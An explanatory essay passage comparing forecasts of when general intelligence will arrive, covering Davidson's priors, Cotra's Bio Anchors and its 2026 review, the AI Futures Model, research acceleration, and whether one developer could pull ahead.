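Another weakness is that the count treats every insight above the threshold as equal. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gains they studied, and that the value of both depended on scale. A count would give the transformer the same weight as an idea that helped far less. It also leaves out compute. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five forecasting models, they gave this one 3%.

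### Forecasting from past failures

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoids guessing how many insights remain. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built general intelligence. Davidson counts a program as general intelligence if it can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

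The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every possible chance is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of success in the next year, after n failures, as 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the probability for the next year was 1/66. The probability of at least one success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was about 20%.

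This rule, implausibly, would have given researchers an even chance of success in their first year. Davidson thought about 1 in 300 was more sensible, judging by other ambitious technologies scientists have attempted. Starting from 1/300, the yearly chance falls only to 1/364 after 64 failures, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. The long record of failure makes little difference because someone who starts with such low odds wouldn't expect quick success.

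Besides years, Davidson defined trials as percentage increases in the total amount of research, which raised the estimate to 8%, or in the compute used for the largest systems, which raised it to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so he expected an unusually large number of these trials before 2036. Combining the three definitions, and allowing some chance that general intelligence is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of general intelligence by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other reasonable choices put the 2036 figure between 1% and 18%.

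Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must achieve several goals, which is the closest he came to modelling missing insights. It gave similar results for 2036, since he assumed nothing about how many of the goals researchers had already achieved. His figures are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the technology. He deliberately left out evidence such as language models' current ability to write working programs, so a forecaster has to adjust the figures for it.

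### Forecasting from compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, applied the scale view more directly. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take and when a developer could afford it.

Nobody knew the right amount of compute, so she averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the ones she found plausible. One was based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another on all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The guesses ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she ended up with a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

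In this forecast, insights matter mainly because they reduce the compute a developer needs. A new training method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as halving the price of chips.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole method. He argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but they know almost nothing about how much researchers would need.

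He used the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but nobody knew how to make them think.

Other forecasts of this kind look better today. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, each used the brain's computing power to predict general intelligence in the late 2020s. Many AI developers now consider that date realistic.

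### How Cotra's forecast fared

In February 2026, Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Forecasters in this tradition measure progress in effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were fairly good. Her main error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. She had warned that she spent the least time on this part. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match an older network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not directly optimise a system that nobody had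 built.

Differences in the yearly growth rate compound, so they can move a forecast by years. Alexander describes the distance to general intelligence as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. If developers started in 2020, they would reach general intelligence in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Crox put the newer figures into a more detailed model that Davidson had built on Cotra's work, and got 2030.

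So the forecast was wrong mainly in the term that covers new ideas and better data. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that progress in knowledge was much harder to quantify than progress in hardware. But Alexander's correction still treats better methods as steadily reducing the compute required. With that better estimate of the factors besides scale, the scale view did rather well, giving a date that many forecasters now find plausible.

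The rate of software progress is still very uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, the combined growth since 2020 would cross twelve orders of magnitude in 2034 at the low end of his range, 2027 at his best guess and 2025 at the high end. The last date has already passed, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

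Yudkowsky had another reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find a new paradigm first. He had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Alexander concludes that timelines did turn out to be shorter, but because existing methods improved so quickly, and he sees no new paradigm so far.

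*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that there was one. Around 2024, developers learned to improve answers by letting models reason longer before responding. This adds compute when people use a model, but Cotra's forecast had counted only the compute used to train one. By one rough estimate, GPT-5 took only two or three times as much compute to train as GPT-4, although each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

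A reader answers that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't scale it up nearly as far as they scaled up training. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* concedes that the change doesn't feel quite as large as the switch to transformers. Both sides accept that reasoning models were a real advance, but they disagree about whether it was big enough to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, and nobody had set a threshold beforehand.

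### Extrapolating from what AI can do

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its forecast on measurements of AI systems instead of comparisons with the brain. It starts from a graph of models' time horizons by METR, a non-profit that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extend the graph's trend to the horizon they think an AI would need to do all of a leading developer's coding.

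For example, suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and coding can be fully automated once the horizon reaches 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Getting there takes five doublings, which is 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and almost three years if it doubles every seven.

A straight extrapolation leaves out some important changes. Growth in compute may slow as developers run short of chips, money or electricity, while AI that helps with research may speed up progress. The forecasters also think each doubling of the time horizon may eventually become easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. They chose many of the numbers for these effects by intuition.

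In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032 for full automation of coding, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The project has since published updates, so these figures mainly illustrate the method. His range is very lopsided, with half the probability falling within seven years of the forecast and the next 40% spread over more than fifty.

The model treats new ideas as the product of research effort, which yields less as good ideas become harder to find, and doesn't list specific insights that researchers must reach. If general intelligence requires something that current methods can't provide, the model may not account for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, is unimpressed by most claims that current methods have such a limit, because developers have overcome one supposed limit after another. But he finds two of them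 especially plausible: current systems may be unable to keep learning on the job, and they may need too much data. These are close to Patel's and Sutskever's complaints.

### Whether AI can find the insights

If AI systems can do research, past rates of discovery may be a poor guide to future ones. The AI Futures model divides research into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Automating coding alone is not enough to make progress explode. If coding takes half the time needed to test an idea and waiting for experiments takes the rest, an AI that codes instantly only doubles the pace. Better taste helps more, because researchers then learn more from each experiment.

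Whether AI progress then speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. An endless series of such doublings would fit into four years, so in practice progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down.

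Hanson had criticised this kind of calculation in 2008, saying that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else. Economies contain many such loops, yet growth usually stays exponential because other factors hold it back. The AI Futures model includes limited compute and diminishing returns, which addresses his objection in part. Some of its simulations go from automated research to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until developers get more compute. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year of fully automated coding at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

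Developers have begun to publish measurements of how much AI research their models lead. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to produce these ratings, and the figures don't show how many of the resulting ideas were important. A system could lead a lot of testing and engineering without ever proposing an idea as important as the transformer, though that would free people to look for such ideas.

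### A change with little warning

Byrnes expects the decisive idea to come from outside language models, and his forecast differs from the others mainly in how it spreads probability over time. If the brain has a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found, progress on existing benchmarks is little help in predicting when someone will find it. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance of finding it each year. They would have about a 50% chance of finding it within 23 years, but they could also find it next year, and the yearly chance would stay at 3% until they did.

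His highest estimate for getting from a clearly relevant system to superintelligence is thirty person-years. Even that would take a team of thirty only a year if its members could all work in parallel, which would leave governments and rival companies very little time to respond.

If a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system, as he guesses, a project could not rely on owning more chips than everyone else. Its lead would last only until the idea leaked, because thousands of people could then copy it. So an insight that needs little compute could produce either a single dominant AI or many competing ones, depending on how quickly the first system improved and how soon the idea leaked.

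### Whether one project pulls ahead

Hanson's favourite historical test case for a lead based on insight was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart described how computers could help people think, and how a team could use its own tools to build better tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few inventors have understood the future of their field so early. Yet Engelbart's group never came close to dominating the computer industry, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and broken up.

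Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought AI differed from other tools in how quickly a project's output improves the project itself. A computer mouse makes its inventors only slightly better at inventing, whereas a smarter AI might be much better at designing the next AI.

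Hanson also said that leads tend to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when competitors have unequal resources, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They tend to shrink when information leaks and when competitors share standards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a recent example. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes three techniques that let the company release the best open model of its time with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best. Then, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and had kept most of its methods secret.

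This supports Hanson's expectation that rivals will catch up quickly. DeepSeek's new ideas helped it close a gap, and by publishing them it gave up some of the advantage they might have brought. But it's a single case, and DeepSeek had the easier task of following. Once o1 existed, everyone knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. A company that kept its best system secret would not give rivals that hint.

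Leads in compute may be harder to close. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The most important ideas seem to help more at larger scales, so even if two developers shared all their ideas, the one with more compute could pull further ahead.

A broader test would measure how long each leading model stays ahead across many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks, suits this purpose. But very small gaps between models may depend on the statistical method, which Epoch AI changed in November 2026.

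### Why current forecasts differ

By early 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts of general intelligence fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. Similarly, Epoch AI noted in 2022 that the forecasting models that ignored the details of AI technology gave a substantial chance of success only after several centuries. It took these forecasts to represent futures that need several unforeseen breakthroughs.

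Some of the disagreement, however, is about definitions. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for one definition of general intelligence and 2116 for another. That 69-year difference is far larger than the gap between most optimists and sceptics. Lifland's dates for automated coding and Cotra's for transformative AI also refer to different events, so comparing them directly exaggerates some differences and hides others.

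Even when forecasters use the same definition, missing insights can account for a large gap. Suppose they all agree that if current methods are enough, general intelligence will arrive at a random time in the ten years from the start of 2027. They also agree that if a new insight is necessary, each year brings a 2% chance of success. They disagree only about whether current methods are enough:

| Chance that current methods are enough | Chance of general intelligence by the end of 2036 | Median date |
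|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 92% | 2032 |
| 70% | 75% | 2033 |
| 30% | 43% | 2043 |
| 10% | 26% | 2056 |

Lowering confidence in current methods from 90% to 70% moves the median by only about a year, but lowering it from 30% to 10% moves the median by more than twelve. A forecaster who is fairly confident in current methods can therefore mostly ignore the possibility of missing insights when choosing a median date. For a sceptic, the median depends almost entirely on the 2% a year, which nobody has a good way to estimate.
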